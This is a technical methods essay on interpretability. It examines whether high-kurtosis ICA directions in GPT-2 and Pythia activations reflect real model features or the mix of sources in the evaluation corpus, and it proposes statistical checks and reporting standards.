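Missed activations change a direction's kurtosis by lowering p, the share of positions where it is active. Suppose a topic direction with a separation of 10 is active at 0.5 percent of positions in an English corpus, giving a κ of 21.5. If it responded to only half of the same passages in Serbian, its share would be 0.25 percent and its κ would be 15.7. Two corpora can therefore cover the same topics and still give different rankings, because the model does not respond equally to the same content in every language.

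## Is a direction that fires only in rare contexts an artifact?

The same direction can come first in a ranking by κ on one corpus and last on another. A sceptic might conclude that the directions such rankings turn up are artifacts of the corpus. The argument would go like this:

1. The κ of a direction depends on the share of one source in the evaluation corpus.
2. Whoever built the corpus chose that share.
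3. A property of the model should not depend on that choice.
4. So a high κ is no evidence that the direction is a feature of the model.

The premises are largely true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

### Why the conclusion does not follow

Measured kurtosis depends strongly on a source's share of the corpus for a direction that separates Turkish from all other text, and much less for one that responds to a common word. Corpus builders choose the shares, but their choice is sometimes relevant to the model. EleutherAI trained its Pythia models on the Pile, so the Pile's shares describe the text those models learned from. They don't describe GPT-2's training text, because GPT-2 is older than the Pile.

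κ depends on both the model and the corpus. A model's average prediction error also changes with the text, but it is still informative about the model.

The corpus does not affect how a fixed direction responds to a given sentence. In Liu and Han's test, a GPT-2 Small component labelled "gaming language" scored 21.5 on a new sentence advising players not to fight before a dragon appears, and 0.2 on a sentence of the same form about leaving before dinner. If Pile-10k had contained twice as much gaming text, the scale of these scores would have changed, because ICA sets the variance over the corpus to 1, but the same direction would still have separated the two sentences.

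A high κ is evidence that a direction is a feature if features have a high κ more often than other directions do on the same corpus. This can be true even though both frequencies depend on the corpus. The corpus also affects how strongly a low κ counts against a feature. A high κ on a corpus with a little Turkish is evidence for a Turkish feature, but a low κ on a corpus that is half Turkish is very weak evidence against one, because even a perfect Turkish detector would have a low κ there.

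Firing rarely doesn't make the Turkish detector an artifact. It fires rarely because the corpus contains little Turkish, and the model may still compute and use it whenever Turkish appears. The search for heavy tails is meant to find directions that respond to few inputs, so it would be odd to reject a direction for doing so.

The argument is also too broad, because if dependence on the corpus made a result worthless, every method that learns from activations would produce worthless results. The variance of a direction depends on the corpus, and so does the dictionary an SAE learns, since training on text without Turkish doesn't push an SAE to learn a Turkish direction.

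### What "inflated" is compared with

Even the weaker claim that a rare source inflates κ needs a reference value, and κ on any corpus depends on that corpus's mix of sources. For example, a code direction with a separation of 10 has a κ of 23.5 on a corpus with 1 percent code, 4.1 with 10 percent, and −1.8 with 50 percent. If the model's training text was 10 percent code, 23.5 is inflated relative to training. If people use the model as a coding assistant and half of the text it processes is code, both 23.5 and 4.1 are inflated relative to use.

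The training mixture is a sensible reference for how rare a kind of text was during training, although developers often don't publish it. The text a model processes in deployment is a better reference for monitoring a direction there.

When every source gets an equal share of the corpus, κ still depends on how finely the researcher divides the sources. With the Pile's 22 sources at equal shares, the code direction would have a κ of 11.3. Counting the 21 languages of EuroParl as separate sources would bring the total to 42 and raise κ to 18.1, with no change to the model or the direction.

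### An audit of 150 components

Liu and Han's audit of 150 randomly chosen ICA components is the best available test of what high-κ directions respond to. For each component, the annotators proposed a label for the side with the strongest example, wrote prompts that should and should not activate it, and revised the label until it matched the results. They had high confidence in 127 labels, medium in 8 and low in 7, and could find no clear label for the remaining 8 components. A second annotator tested the 127 high-confidence labels with new contrasting prompts and judged 121 supported and 6 partly supported.

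The table lists κ for the word "after" and for components that respond to particular kinds of text. The last column gives the largest share p of token positions at which a component could be active under the location-mixture model, found by setting κ equal to the ceiling 1/(p(1−p)) − 6.

| Annotators' label | κ | Largest possible share of positions |
|---|---|---|
| the word "after" | 298 | 0.3% |
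| memorized string in code (low confidence) | 184 | 0.5% |
| citation marker | 94 | 1.0% |
| legal document format | 56 | 1.6% |
| study protocol | 46 | 2.0% |
| Turkish language | 28 | 3.0% |
| object in a mechanical patent | 21 | 3.9% |
| JavaScript translation code | 17 | 4.6% |
| low-level programming languages | 13 | 5.6% |

These components seem to respond to narrow patterns within the Pile's large sources, because their κ is too high for any of them to be a simple detector for a whole source. Court opinions make up an estimated 3 percent of the positions in truncated Pile-10k, so a detector for all of them would have a κ of at most about 28, half that of the "legal document format" component. Code makes up an estimated 10.6 percent, so a code detector would have a κ of at most about 4.6, well below the values for the JavaScript and low-level language components. The components' κ still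 depends on the sources' shares of the corpus, because a corpus with no code contains no JavaScript translation files.

Components that detect common words also have a higher κ than most of the components tied to a kind of text. Eight of the ten highest values in the audit belong to components that the annotators classed as word detectors, including those for "any" (194), "down" (191) and "have" (163). The median κ is about 45 for the 54 word components and 13 for the 15 components classed as responding to genre or broad topic. So the rarity of a source is only one cause of a high κ, and not the main one in this sample.

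By a count from Liu and Han's full list, only one of the ten components in the audit with a κ below 2 has a high-confidence label, compared with 126 of the other 140. The proportion with such a label rises only from 88 percent for κ between 2 and 50 to about 95 percent for κ above 50. On this corpus, κ distinguished components that people could label from those they could not, but it was a poor guide to which of the clearly non-Gaussian components were easiest to label.

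Two limitations of the audit weaken this evidence somewhat. The annotators could see each component's κ in the interface. The audit also had no comparison group of random directions, which matters because Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns in most sets of top sentences from random directions in BERT. The contrasting prompts partly address the second problem, because a pattern imagined from a few top examples should not hold in new sentences.

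Five of the 150 components come from the models' embedding matrices, which store one fixed vector for each vocabulary entry. Liu and Han fitted these components to the vocabulary instead of to text, so the mixture of sources in Pile-10k should not affect their κ. One, for the word "where", has a κ of 107.

### Context length and kurtosis

Components with higher κ tend to need less context (the correlations range from −0.41 to −0.50), which also suggests that high κ comes mainly from local triggers. If it came mostly from document-level properties such as genre, the components with the highest κ would tend to need more context.

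A short context does not show that a component is independent of the corpus's composition, because a single token can reveal the source. The Turkish component needs an average of 1.2 tokens of context, and the second annotator renamed it "Turkish-language token/subword". The component for legal document format needs 1.9.

Depth may also explain part of the correlation when it is computed across all layers. Early layers contain mostly components that need one or two tokens, and many of the highest values in the audit come from the first three layers.

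### Information that a classifier can find

The annotators' labels describe the text that activates a component, but they don't show whether the model uses it. The sceptic's worry is strongest on this second point, because a direction may separate two clusters of text without any later computation depending on it.

Such a separation can arise easily because Turkish and English use different tokens. Each token adds its own vector to the residual stream, so the average activation differs between the two languages. This would be true even of a network with random weights, which computes nothing useful.

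Liu and Han ran two tests of usefulness, but neither settles whether a direction that fires only in rare contexts is an artifact. In sparse probing, they picked the few components that best distinguished one class of text, such as world news, and trained a classifier on those alone. ICA components did about as well as SAE features and better than principal components, the directions of greatest variance. This shows that a few components contain much of the information about a class. But world news is a kind of text, so a direction that only separated kinds of text would also do well on this test.

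In the other test, targeted probe perturbation, Liu and Han set the components most associated with a class to zero, rebuilt the activation, and measured how much the outputs of classifiers for that class and for other classes changed. ICA had more selective effects than SAEs when they removed a small or moderate number of components, but SAEs matched or outperformed ICA when they removed many. The score measures changes in classifiers that the researchers trained, not in the model's own predictions, so removing information can affect the score even if the model doesn't use that information. Liu and Han also caution that the test is sensitive to its settings and should not be interpreted on its own.

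### Information that the model does not use

Several experiments have found information in activations that seemed to have little effect on the output. In the most controlled of these, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026, *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*) trained two-layer models on strings of nested brackets, where the model must choose the type of each closing bracket to match the latest unclosed one. Probes (linear classifiers and regressions) could recover the nesting depth from the residual stream, but removing the depth directions did not lower accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention to the matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by about 1 point.

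Sharma and colleagues also found that the depth and distance directions help determine where the model attends. So the lack of an effect shows only that the model can solve the task without these directions, and it may still use them.

Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, found a similar gap between layers of Llama-3.3-70B. The model took part in 28 synthetic dialogues with partners at four levels of expertise, which the dialogues never stated. A probe at layer 8 identified the partner's level with 79 percent accuracy, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Okamoto and Sarti then took two dialogues that differed in expertise and added the difference between their activations to one of them. Doing this at layer 8 moved the reading of a last-layer probe by only 1 percent of the gap between the dialogues, while doing it at layer 36 moved the reading by 86 percent. The last-layer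 probe is unreliable because expertise is barely decodable at that layer, but comparing the final activations without a probe showed the same transition. The exact layers mean little because the study used only one model and 28 dialogues.

The German neurons in a small Pythia model are closer to the directions that a kurtosis search might find. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons that distinguish German from English in the Pile's European Parliament text. They found 229 that did so with an F1 score above 0.85 in at least one checkpoint saved during training. (F1 combines the share of German text caught with the share of detections that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) Most of the 229 had no noticeable effect on the model's prediction of either language when fixed at their average value on English text.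 Many were accurate for only a short time early in training, so the count overstates how many German detectors in the finished model have no noticeable effect.

One of these neurons separated the languages well before the model relied on it. Its F1 reached 0.9 by checkpoint 13 and 0.97 by checkpoint 30. Fixing its value raised the prediction loss on German text by only 0.4 percent at checkpoint 20, but by over 10 percent at checkpoint 100. κ could not have revealed this growing reliance, because it depends only on how the neuron's values are distributed.

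The same neuron is an example of how κ can be low even for a component the model uses heavily. If the neuron's values in each language were Gaussian with equal spread, an F1 of 0.97 on balanced data would imply a separation of about 3.8. The highest κ possible at that separation is 2.5, whatever the share of German. A researcher who inspected only components with κ in the tens would miss this neuron.

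Similarly, what activates an SAE feature can differ from what the feature does. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) gives *Gemma 2* features two scores, both based on the tokens that a feature promotes most. The input score measures how well these tokens match the text that activates the feature, and the output score measures how well they match the feature's effect on generated text. Features with high output scores were much better for steering the model, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant. Kurtosis is computed from activations alone, so this evidence suggests that it is not a reliable way to find the directions that most influence the output.

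A direction that separates clusters may still affect the model's output. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen et al., 2026) models 100 million activations from the Pile as a mixture of up to 32,000 Gaussian clusters. Some clusters are narrow, such as one for the token "National", and others cover broad topics such as films. Moving an activation towards a cluster's centre steered the output, and in most settings it did so better than SAE features. Position relative to clusters can therefore affect what the model writes, though this does not show that the model relies on a particular cluster without such an intervention.

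### Why agreement between models is not enough

Finding the same direction in separately trained models makes an accident of one training run unlikely, but it does not rule out an artifact of the training data or the evaluation text. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that recur across GPT-2 models with different random starting points, including one that is active in medical text and many that are always active in non-English text. These models had the same training data, and the researchers compared them on the same text from the Pile.

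Under the location-mixture model, the correlation between two such neurons depends on the corpus in much the same way as κ. Suppose that each neuron shifts by δ on medical text and that their variation within each source is unrelated. Their covariance is then p(1−p)δ², and dividing by the variance of either neuron gives a correlation of

p(1−p)δ² / (1 + p(1−p)δ²)

The correlation equals R, the fraction of variance that comes from the difference between sources. With a separation of 10, it is 0.09 if medical text makes up 0.1 percent of the corpus, 0.5 at 1 percent, and 0.9 at 10 percent. Gurnee and colleagues classed a neuron as universal if its correlation exceeded a random baseline by more than 0.5, so whether the same pair meets that threshold could depend on the corpus.

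Agreement between models also doesn't show whether they use the direction. If two languages have different average activations simply because they use different tokens, every model will separate them, whether or not it uses the separation.

### Removing neurons that respond to rare contexts

The most direct evidence comes from changing a unit's activity and measuring the effect on the model's predictions. In several cases, changing units that respond to only one kind of text affected the model's predictions on that text.

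*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes Pythia context neurons for French, the programming language Go, and US patents. The Go neuron is active on the keyword "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages, which suggests it helps the model distinguish identical tokens that have different roles. Setting a context neuron to zero made predictions worse in its own context and hardly affected them elsewhere. None of these neurons matches its label exactly. The French one also responds to French names in other languages, and many code neurons are inactive in comments.

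Removing one neuron raised the loss on French text by 8 percent in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2 percent in one with 6.9 billion parameters and about 44 times as many neurons. The larger model may spread the same work over more neurons, though two models are too few to establish that. Still, the difference means that a small effect from removing one neuron or direction is weak evidence that the model doesn't use what that neuron or direction detects.

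According to Quirke and colleagues, the important German neuron in the 70-million-parameter model works in two ways. It directly raises the probability of common German tokens, and it allows later neurons to complete common German sequences. Holding the neuron's activation fixed more than doubled the loss on German three-token sequences chosen because they depended on the neuron.

Neurons specific to one culture can also affect a model's predictions. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) measured this with perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse. Zeroing culture-specific neurons in Llama-3.1-8B raised perplexity most on text related to the same culture. Neurons associated with a culture but not with a language accounted for about 76 percent of the effect.

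Evidence on language neurons is mixed. Le and Li masked Vietnamese neurons that an earlier method had selected by how often they were active in each language, and accuracy on a Vietnamese reading test rose from 37 to 38 percent. Masking the Vietnamese neurons that they chose by kurtosis lowered accuracy by 15 points in Vietnamese, but also by 11 in English and 7 in Chinese.

*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* used the same activity-based selection on Llama-3.2-1B and found larger effects. Zeroing the Hindi neurons selected on both ordinary and word-shuffled text multiplied Hindi perplexity by 2.8, compared with 1.06 for random neurons. In another test, replacing the activity of neurons tied to Hindi's native script with their average activity on English text made the model switch to writing fluent English.

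The two studies used different models and measures, which may explain the disagreement. A multiple-choice score can stay the same while predictions get worse, especially when it starts only about 12 points above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The Hindi results are particularly relevant to the Turkish component because the neurons respond to a language's tokens in any order. Even a detector for surface features of a rare language can be necessary for the model's performance.

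These tests have to use text in which the direction is active. Suppose that removing a Turkish direction raises the loss on Turkish by 10 percent. If Turkish makes up 0.1 percent of the corpus, and the loss per token is similar in all languages, the average loss rises by only 0.01 percent. A researcher looking only at that average could dismiss the direction as unused, even though the model depends on it for Turkish.

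## Tests that separate corpus composition from structure within each text type

Interventions show whether a model uses a direction, but they are too slow to run on every entry in a ranking. A researcher who has stored the projections, source and document for each token position can first work out how much of each κ comes from the mixture of texts. Few of the checks below have published results for activation directions, so most of the numbers are calculated from the mixture models.

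### An exact split by source

For each source, let w be its share of the token positions, v its variance along the direction, t its third central moment and c its fourth cumulant. Let d be the source's mean minus the overall mean, and v̄ the average of v weighted by share. With every sum running over the sources, the fourth cumulant of the whole corpus is

c₄ = Σwc + 3Σw(v − v̄)² + [Σwd⁴ − 3(Σwd²)²] + 4Σwtd + 6Σw(v − v̄)d²

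The five terms are:

- **Within sources**, Σwc: the average within-source fourth cumulant.
- **Variances**, 3Σw(v − v̄)²: three times the variance of the source variances.
- **Means**, Σwd⁴ − 3(Σwd²)²: the fourth cumulant of the source means.
- **Skew and mean**, 4Σwtd: positive when sources with high means also have long upper tails.
- **Variance and mean**, 6Σw(v − v̄)d²: positive when the sources far from the overall mean are also the widest.

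Brillinger proved the general rule, now called the law of total cumulance, in *The Calculation of Cumulants via Conditioning* (1969) and gave mixtures as the first example. For the fourth cumulant, the rule adds one term for each way of dividing four copies of a quantity into groups. Of the 15 ways, one keeps all four together, four split off a single copy, three make two pairs, six make one pair and two singles, and one separates all four. These counts are the coefficients in the formula.

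The total variance is σ² = v̄ + Σwd². Dividing each term by σ⁴ gives its contribution to κ, and the contributions add up to κ exactly, whatever the shapes of the distributions. Some can be negative, so reporting them in units of κ is safer than using percentages.

Suppose a direction separates a source that makes up 1 percent of the corpus from all other text. Projections are Gaussian with variance 1 in both groups, and the group means are 10 apart. Only the means term is nonzero, so all of the excess kurtosis comes from the difference between the means. Σwd⁴ is 96.1 and 3(Σwd²)² is 2.9, which leaves 93.1. The total variance is 1.99, so κ = 93.1/1.99² = 23.5.

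If a direction marks a common word that shifts the projection by 20 standard deviations and occurs at 0.1 percent of positions in every source, all sources have the same mean and variance. The within-source term then accounts for the whole κ of 81, and every other term is zero. The within-source share hardly changes if the word is unevenly spread. For example, if half the corpus is code that never contains the word, κ falls to 55, but 99.6 percent of that still comes from the within-source term.

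### Kurtosis within each source

The simplest check is to compute κ separately for each source. A direction that tracks a word has a high κ in every source that uses the word, while a direction that only separates sources has a κ near zero in each. The within-source term in the split weights each source's κ by its share and by the square of its variance, so a source with high variance can determine most of that term.

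Le and Li used a version of this comparison to select neurons whose relevance had high kurtosis in one language and low kurtosis in the others. A researcher looking for structure shared by all kinds of text would instead select directions with high κ in every source.

Which terms matter probably depends on the layer. Haider and colleagues found that in GPT-2, the average kurtosis within a class of texts moved steadily towards the Gaussian value with depth. The classes overlapped heavily in early layers and began to separate around layers 5 and 6. If the same holds for token positions and whole sources, the means term should grow with depth as the within-source term shrinks.

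Low κ within every source does not prove that a direction is useless, since a direction that detects Turkish perfectly would also have low κ there. High κ within a source can come from a template that fills part of that source. If a source has only half a dozen documents, its κ estimate is mostly noise.

### Reweighting stored activations

An activation depends only on the text before it in the same document. Changing the amount of code in the corpus therefore does not change the activations of the other documents, so a researcher can compute κ for a different mixture without running the model again.

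The formulas come from O'Neill (2021), in *Decompositions for Sum-of-Powers Statistics and the Sample Central Moments*. Writing μ₄ for the fourth central moment of a source, they amount to

κ = Σw(μ₄ + 4td + 6vd² + d⁴) / [Σw(v + d²)]² − 3

Repeating the calculation with different values of w for code gives a curve of κ against code's share. Each new value requires scaling the other shares so that all the shares add up to 1, then recomputing the overall mean and each d. The table gives calculated curves for four directions.

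| Direction | 0.1% code | 1% code | 10% code | 50% code | 100% code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separates code from other text (δ = 10) | 8.2 | 23.5 | 4.1 | −1.8 | 0 |
| Marks a bracket found at one code token in ten (shift of 10) | 1.0 | 8.2 | 23.5 | 10.3 | 4.1 |
| Marks a word equally common everywhere (shift of 20) | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Marks a word equally common outside code, absent from code (shift of 20) | 81 | 81 | 77 | 55 | 0 |

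A single κ of 23.5 could come from either the code direction or the bracket direction, but only the code direction's curve goes negative. A source that differs only in variance would also give a curve that rises and falls, but the curve would never drop below zero.

Reweighting cannot supply text the sample lacks. If code makes up 1 percent of a million positions, raising its share to 50 percent makes half the result depend on 10,000 positions, perhaps from 100 documents. Reweighting also assumes that any added code would resemble the code already sampled.

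The curve describes fixed directions. Rerunning ICA on the new mixture is a different experiment because it changes both the whitening and the search. Liu and Han's pipeline also halves the number of components when a layer fails to converge, so two mixtures may yield different numbers of directions. A refit can use the same stored activations, resampled to the new shares. The researcher then has to match old and new components, for instance by the angle between them. The researcher also needs a second refit, on different documents mixed in the original shares, to measure how much the components change when the mixture stays the same.

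Matching requires some care because ICA gives each component two vectors, which can point in different directions. The reading vector produces the component's scores, and κ describes the projections onto it. Liu and Han use the writing vector to edit activations and to compare components with SAE features.

### Leaving out a source or a document

Leaving out a source is the same as setting its share to zero on the curve. *Dissecting Language Models* (2024) plots the activation distributions of 100 neurons from OPT-125M, a small Meta model, on the Pile without GitHub, the Pile with GitHub, and code alone. It does not rank the distributions by kurtosis.

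Leaving out one document at a time tests whether κ depends on a single text. This takes little computation if the researcher stores, for each document and direction, the sums of the projections and of their squares, cubes and fourth powers. For 10,000 documents and 768 directions, that is about 31 million numbers, compared with 768 million for a million activations. Subtracting one document's sums from the totals gives the moments of the rest. Rounding errors can build up in these sums, and O'Neill gives slower but more stable formulas that update the moments one value at a time.

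Suppose a direction in GPT-2 Small points at one activation that occurs 100 times in a million positions, which gives it a κ of about 51. If all 100 copies are in one machine-generated file, removing the file lowers κ to about zero. If ten documents contain ten copies each, removing any one of them only lowers κ to about 46, which doesn't look unusual. The test should therefore remove near-duplicate documents together.

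Javed applied a similar idea to the daily returns of ten large US stocks, using the fourth cumulant to find the observations that contributed most to the tail. For activations, a useful summary is the number of documents that supply half of the sum of fourth powers. This number can be in the hundreds when the tail comes from a common word, or just one when it comes from a single, very unusual passage.

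### Resampling documents to get intervals for ranks

To estimate how much a direction's rank could change by chance, a researcher can draw 10,000 documents with replacement from the original 10,000, recompute every κ, rank the directions, and repeat this many times. The researcher has to resample whole documents because positions in the same document are not independent.

A Turkish direction with a separation of 10 has a κ of 8.2 in a corpus where ten of the 10,000 documents are Turkish. Across the middle 95 percent of resamples, the number of Turkish documents ranges from about 4 to 17, so κ ranges from about 3.7 to 12.3. In about a fifth of resamples, the Turkish direction would rank above a word direction whose κ stays at 10. If one document supplied the whole tail, about 37 percent of resamples would omit it, and κ would fall sharply in those.

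Resampling documents within each source keeps the sources' shares of the corpus fixed, so the resulting interval reflects only the variation among documents from the same source. Comparing it with an interval that lets the shares vary shows how much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the shares precisely.

Bootstrap intervals for ranks are less reliable than those for κ. Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, proved that the usual bootstrap can misstate the distribution of a rank when several of the quantities are nearly tied, however large the sample. In some of the settings they studied, the bootstrap still gives the interval's length to the right order of magnitude. Drawing fewer documents in each resample than the sample contains can correct the problem, but the researcher has to choose how many.

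Hall and Miller also considered data on thousands of genes measured in the same few people, which resembles hundreds of directions measured on the same documents. They found that resampling people, which preserves the dependence between genes, can give misleading results. Their alternative, the "independent component" bootstrap (unrelated to ICA), resamples separately for each gene.

Other statisticians disagree on whether the bootstrap for ranks is worth repairing. *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) advises against using it at all, after simulations in which its intervals had the right joint coverage only when the true values were very far apart. *Confidence Intervals for Recursive Journal Impact Factors* (2022) keeps it but also uses corrected versions, one of which smooths the ranks and widens the intervals.

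A ranking by κ is likely to contain many near ties, so a statement such as "this direction is 14th" has little support. It is safer to compare directions in pairs and claim an order only where the interval for the difference excludes zero. With 768 directions there are 294,528 pairs, so the intervals need a correction for multiple comparisons.

### Counting the sources in the tail

Researchers usually inspect a direction's strongest examples, so counting which sources those examples come from is a natural next step. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) selected the 20 strongest of 10,000 Pile prompts for each neuron. They used the Pile because its variety would show neurons active in different contexts. Twenty examples are enough to propose a label, but they may be a tiny part of the tail. If a word occurs at 0.1 percent of a million positions, the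 top 20 are only 2 percent of its roughly 1,000 occurrences.

A list of top activations that all come from one source is also weaker evidence than it seems. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a neuron's ten highest values in each pair of datasets and found that the two ranges overlapped only 38 percent of the time. In the other cases, the top ten from the combined datasets would have come entirely from one of them.

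A better count uses the whole tail, summing the fourth powers of each source's deviations from the overall mean and dividing by the total for the corpus. In the example with a 1 percent source, that source supplies 97 percent of the total. If a direction detects a word that is equally common in every source, each source contributes in proportion to its size. This count cannot distinguish a Turkish detector from a detector for one Turkish word, because Turkish text supplies the tail in both cases. The split by source can distinguish them, because the single word would produce a large within-source term.

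### Random directions and a stricter null

Random directions mainly show differences in activation length, and can miss a mixture of text types that affects only one direction. Liu and Han plotted medians and interquartile ranges of kurtosis for random directions, but a ranking selects extreme values. A fair comparison therefore also needs the highest kurtosis values among the random directions and a null that includes a search for high-kurtosis directions.

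One such null would replace each source's activations with Gaussian noise that has the same mean and covariance, and run ICA on the result. This keeps the mixture and removes all other structure, so any high κ that ICA finds comes from the mixture or from chance. For a fixed direction, no simulation is needed because the expected κ is the sum of the variances, means, and variance-and-mean terms, each divided by σ⁴. The null fails for very small sources, since 600 positions cannot determine a covariance in 768 dimensions.

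### Measures that depend less on the tail

If a few extreme positions can dominate κ, a researcher might prefer a measure that gives them less weight. Three candidates are:

- **L-kurtosis.** Draw four positions at random and sort their projections. Take the largest, minus three times the second largest, plus three times the second smallest, minus the smallest. Average a quarter of this over many draws, then divide by half the average gap between two random projections. A Gaussian scores 0.123.
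- **A quantile ratio.** Divide the distance between the 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles by the distance between the 25th and 75th. A Gaussian scores 3.8.
- **The log-cosh contrast.** Standardize the projections and average ln cosh z. A Gaussian scores 0.375, and a heavy tail usually lowers the score. As *Of 'Cocktail Parties' and Exoplanets* (2011) sets out, ICA can use the squared gap from the Gaussian score as its measure of non-Gaussianity.

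The table gives calculated values for three directions with heavy tails.

| Direction | κ | L-kurtosis | Quantile ratio | Log-cosh gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separates a 1% source (δ = 10) | 23.5 | 0.222 | 9.2 | 0.101 |
| Marks a word at 0.1% of positions (shift of 20) | 81 | 0.149 | 3.9 | 0.075 |
| Points at one activation repeated 100 times in a million (GPT-2 Small) | 51 | 0.127 | 3.8 | 0.019 |
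| Gaussian | 0 | 0.123 | 3.8 | 0 |

All three alternatives rank the direction for the repeated passage at the bottom, as intended. But they also lower the rank of the direction for the word, which is a genuine rare feature, and move the direction that separates a source from last place to first. So they protect against a handful of odd passages but not against the mixture of sources. The quantile ratio is almost unaffected by anything that occurs at much less than 0.5 percent of positions. L-kurtosis, like κ, can miss a separation between sources. For perfectly separated sources, it equals the Gaussian value when the smaller source has a share of about 23 percent.

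ICA researchers have debated this trade-off for years. *Independent Component Analysis by Robust Distance Correlation* (2025) calls kurtosis very sensitive to outliers, but notes that rejecting outliers first makes FastICA less efficient on clean data. *Robust Independent Component Analysis by Iterative Maximization of the Kurtosis Contrast* (2010) defends kurtosis as mathematically tractable and convenient, and points out that more robust estimates of it exist. An outlier may be the feature a researcher is looking for, so reporting a robust measure alongside κ seems better than replacing κ.

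Robust measures are also harder to reweight. O'Neill notes that the quantiles of a pooled sample generally cannot be computed from the quantiles of its parts. A researcher who wants curves for the quantile ratio or L-kurtosis has to keep the projections themselves.

### What source labels miss

How much each source contributes to κ depends on how the researcher divides the corpus. In the earlier example of a bracket found at one code token in ten, in a corpus with 10 percent code, κ is 23.5 however the text is labeled, but the contributions change completely with the labels.

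| Contribution to κ | One label for all text | Code and other text | Bracket and other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within sources | 23.5 | 10.5 | 0 |
| Variances | 0 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Means | 0 | 0.01 | 23.5 |
| Skew and mean | 0 | 6.5 | 0 |
| Variance and mean | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Replacing the bracket with a licence header would give the same numbers. When labels are as coarse as "code", a repeated template counts largely as structure within the source. So a high within-source term rules out a simple difference between the labelled sources, but not a mixture at a finer level.

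Finer labels help up to a point. A researcher can label programming languages or known templates. Treating every document as its own source also works, and it requires no judgement about kinds of text. The groups could also come from clustering the activations. Shafran and colleagues have released 12 Gaussian-cluster models for Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B, but some of their clusters correspond to single tokens, so a word feature would show up as a difference between cluster means. If every position were its own group, the within-source term would be zero for every direction.

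There is therefore no single correct way to divide the corpus, and a researcher who tries several could pick whichever gives the preferred answer. The best protection is to choose the labels before looking at the ranking and to report the split at two levels, such as source and document.

### What a kurtosis ranking should report

- The corpus, each source's share of the sampled positions after truncation, the number of documents, and the treatment of duplicates and start markers.
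- Whether the activations were row-normalized, and whether the documents used to compute κ were also used to find the directions.
- For each direction discussed, its overall κ, its κ within each large source, and the five contributions, with the labels used.
- The range of κ as the share of each main source varies, over shares that the sample can support.
- An interval for κ from resampling documents, and the largest change from leaving out one document or group of near-duplicates.
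- The number of documents that supply half of the sum of fourth powers.
- Skewness, one less tail-sensitive measure, and the median and highest κ of random directions on the same activations.
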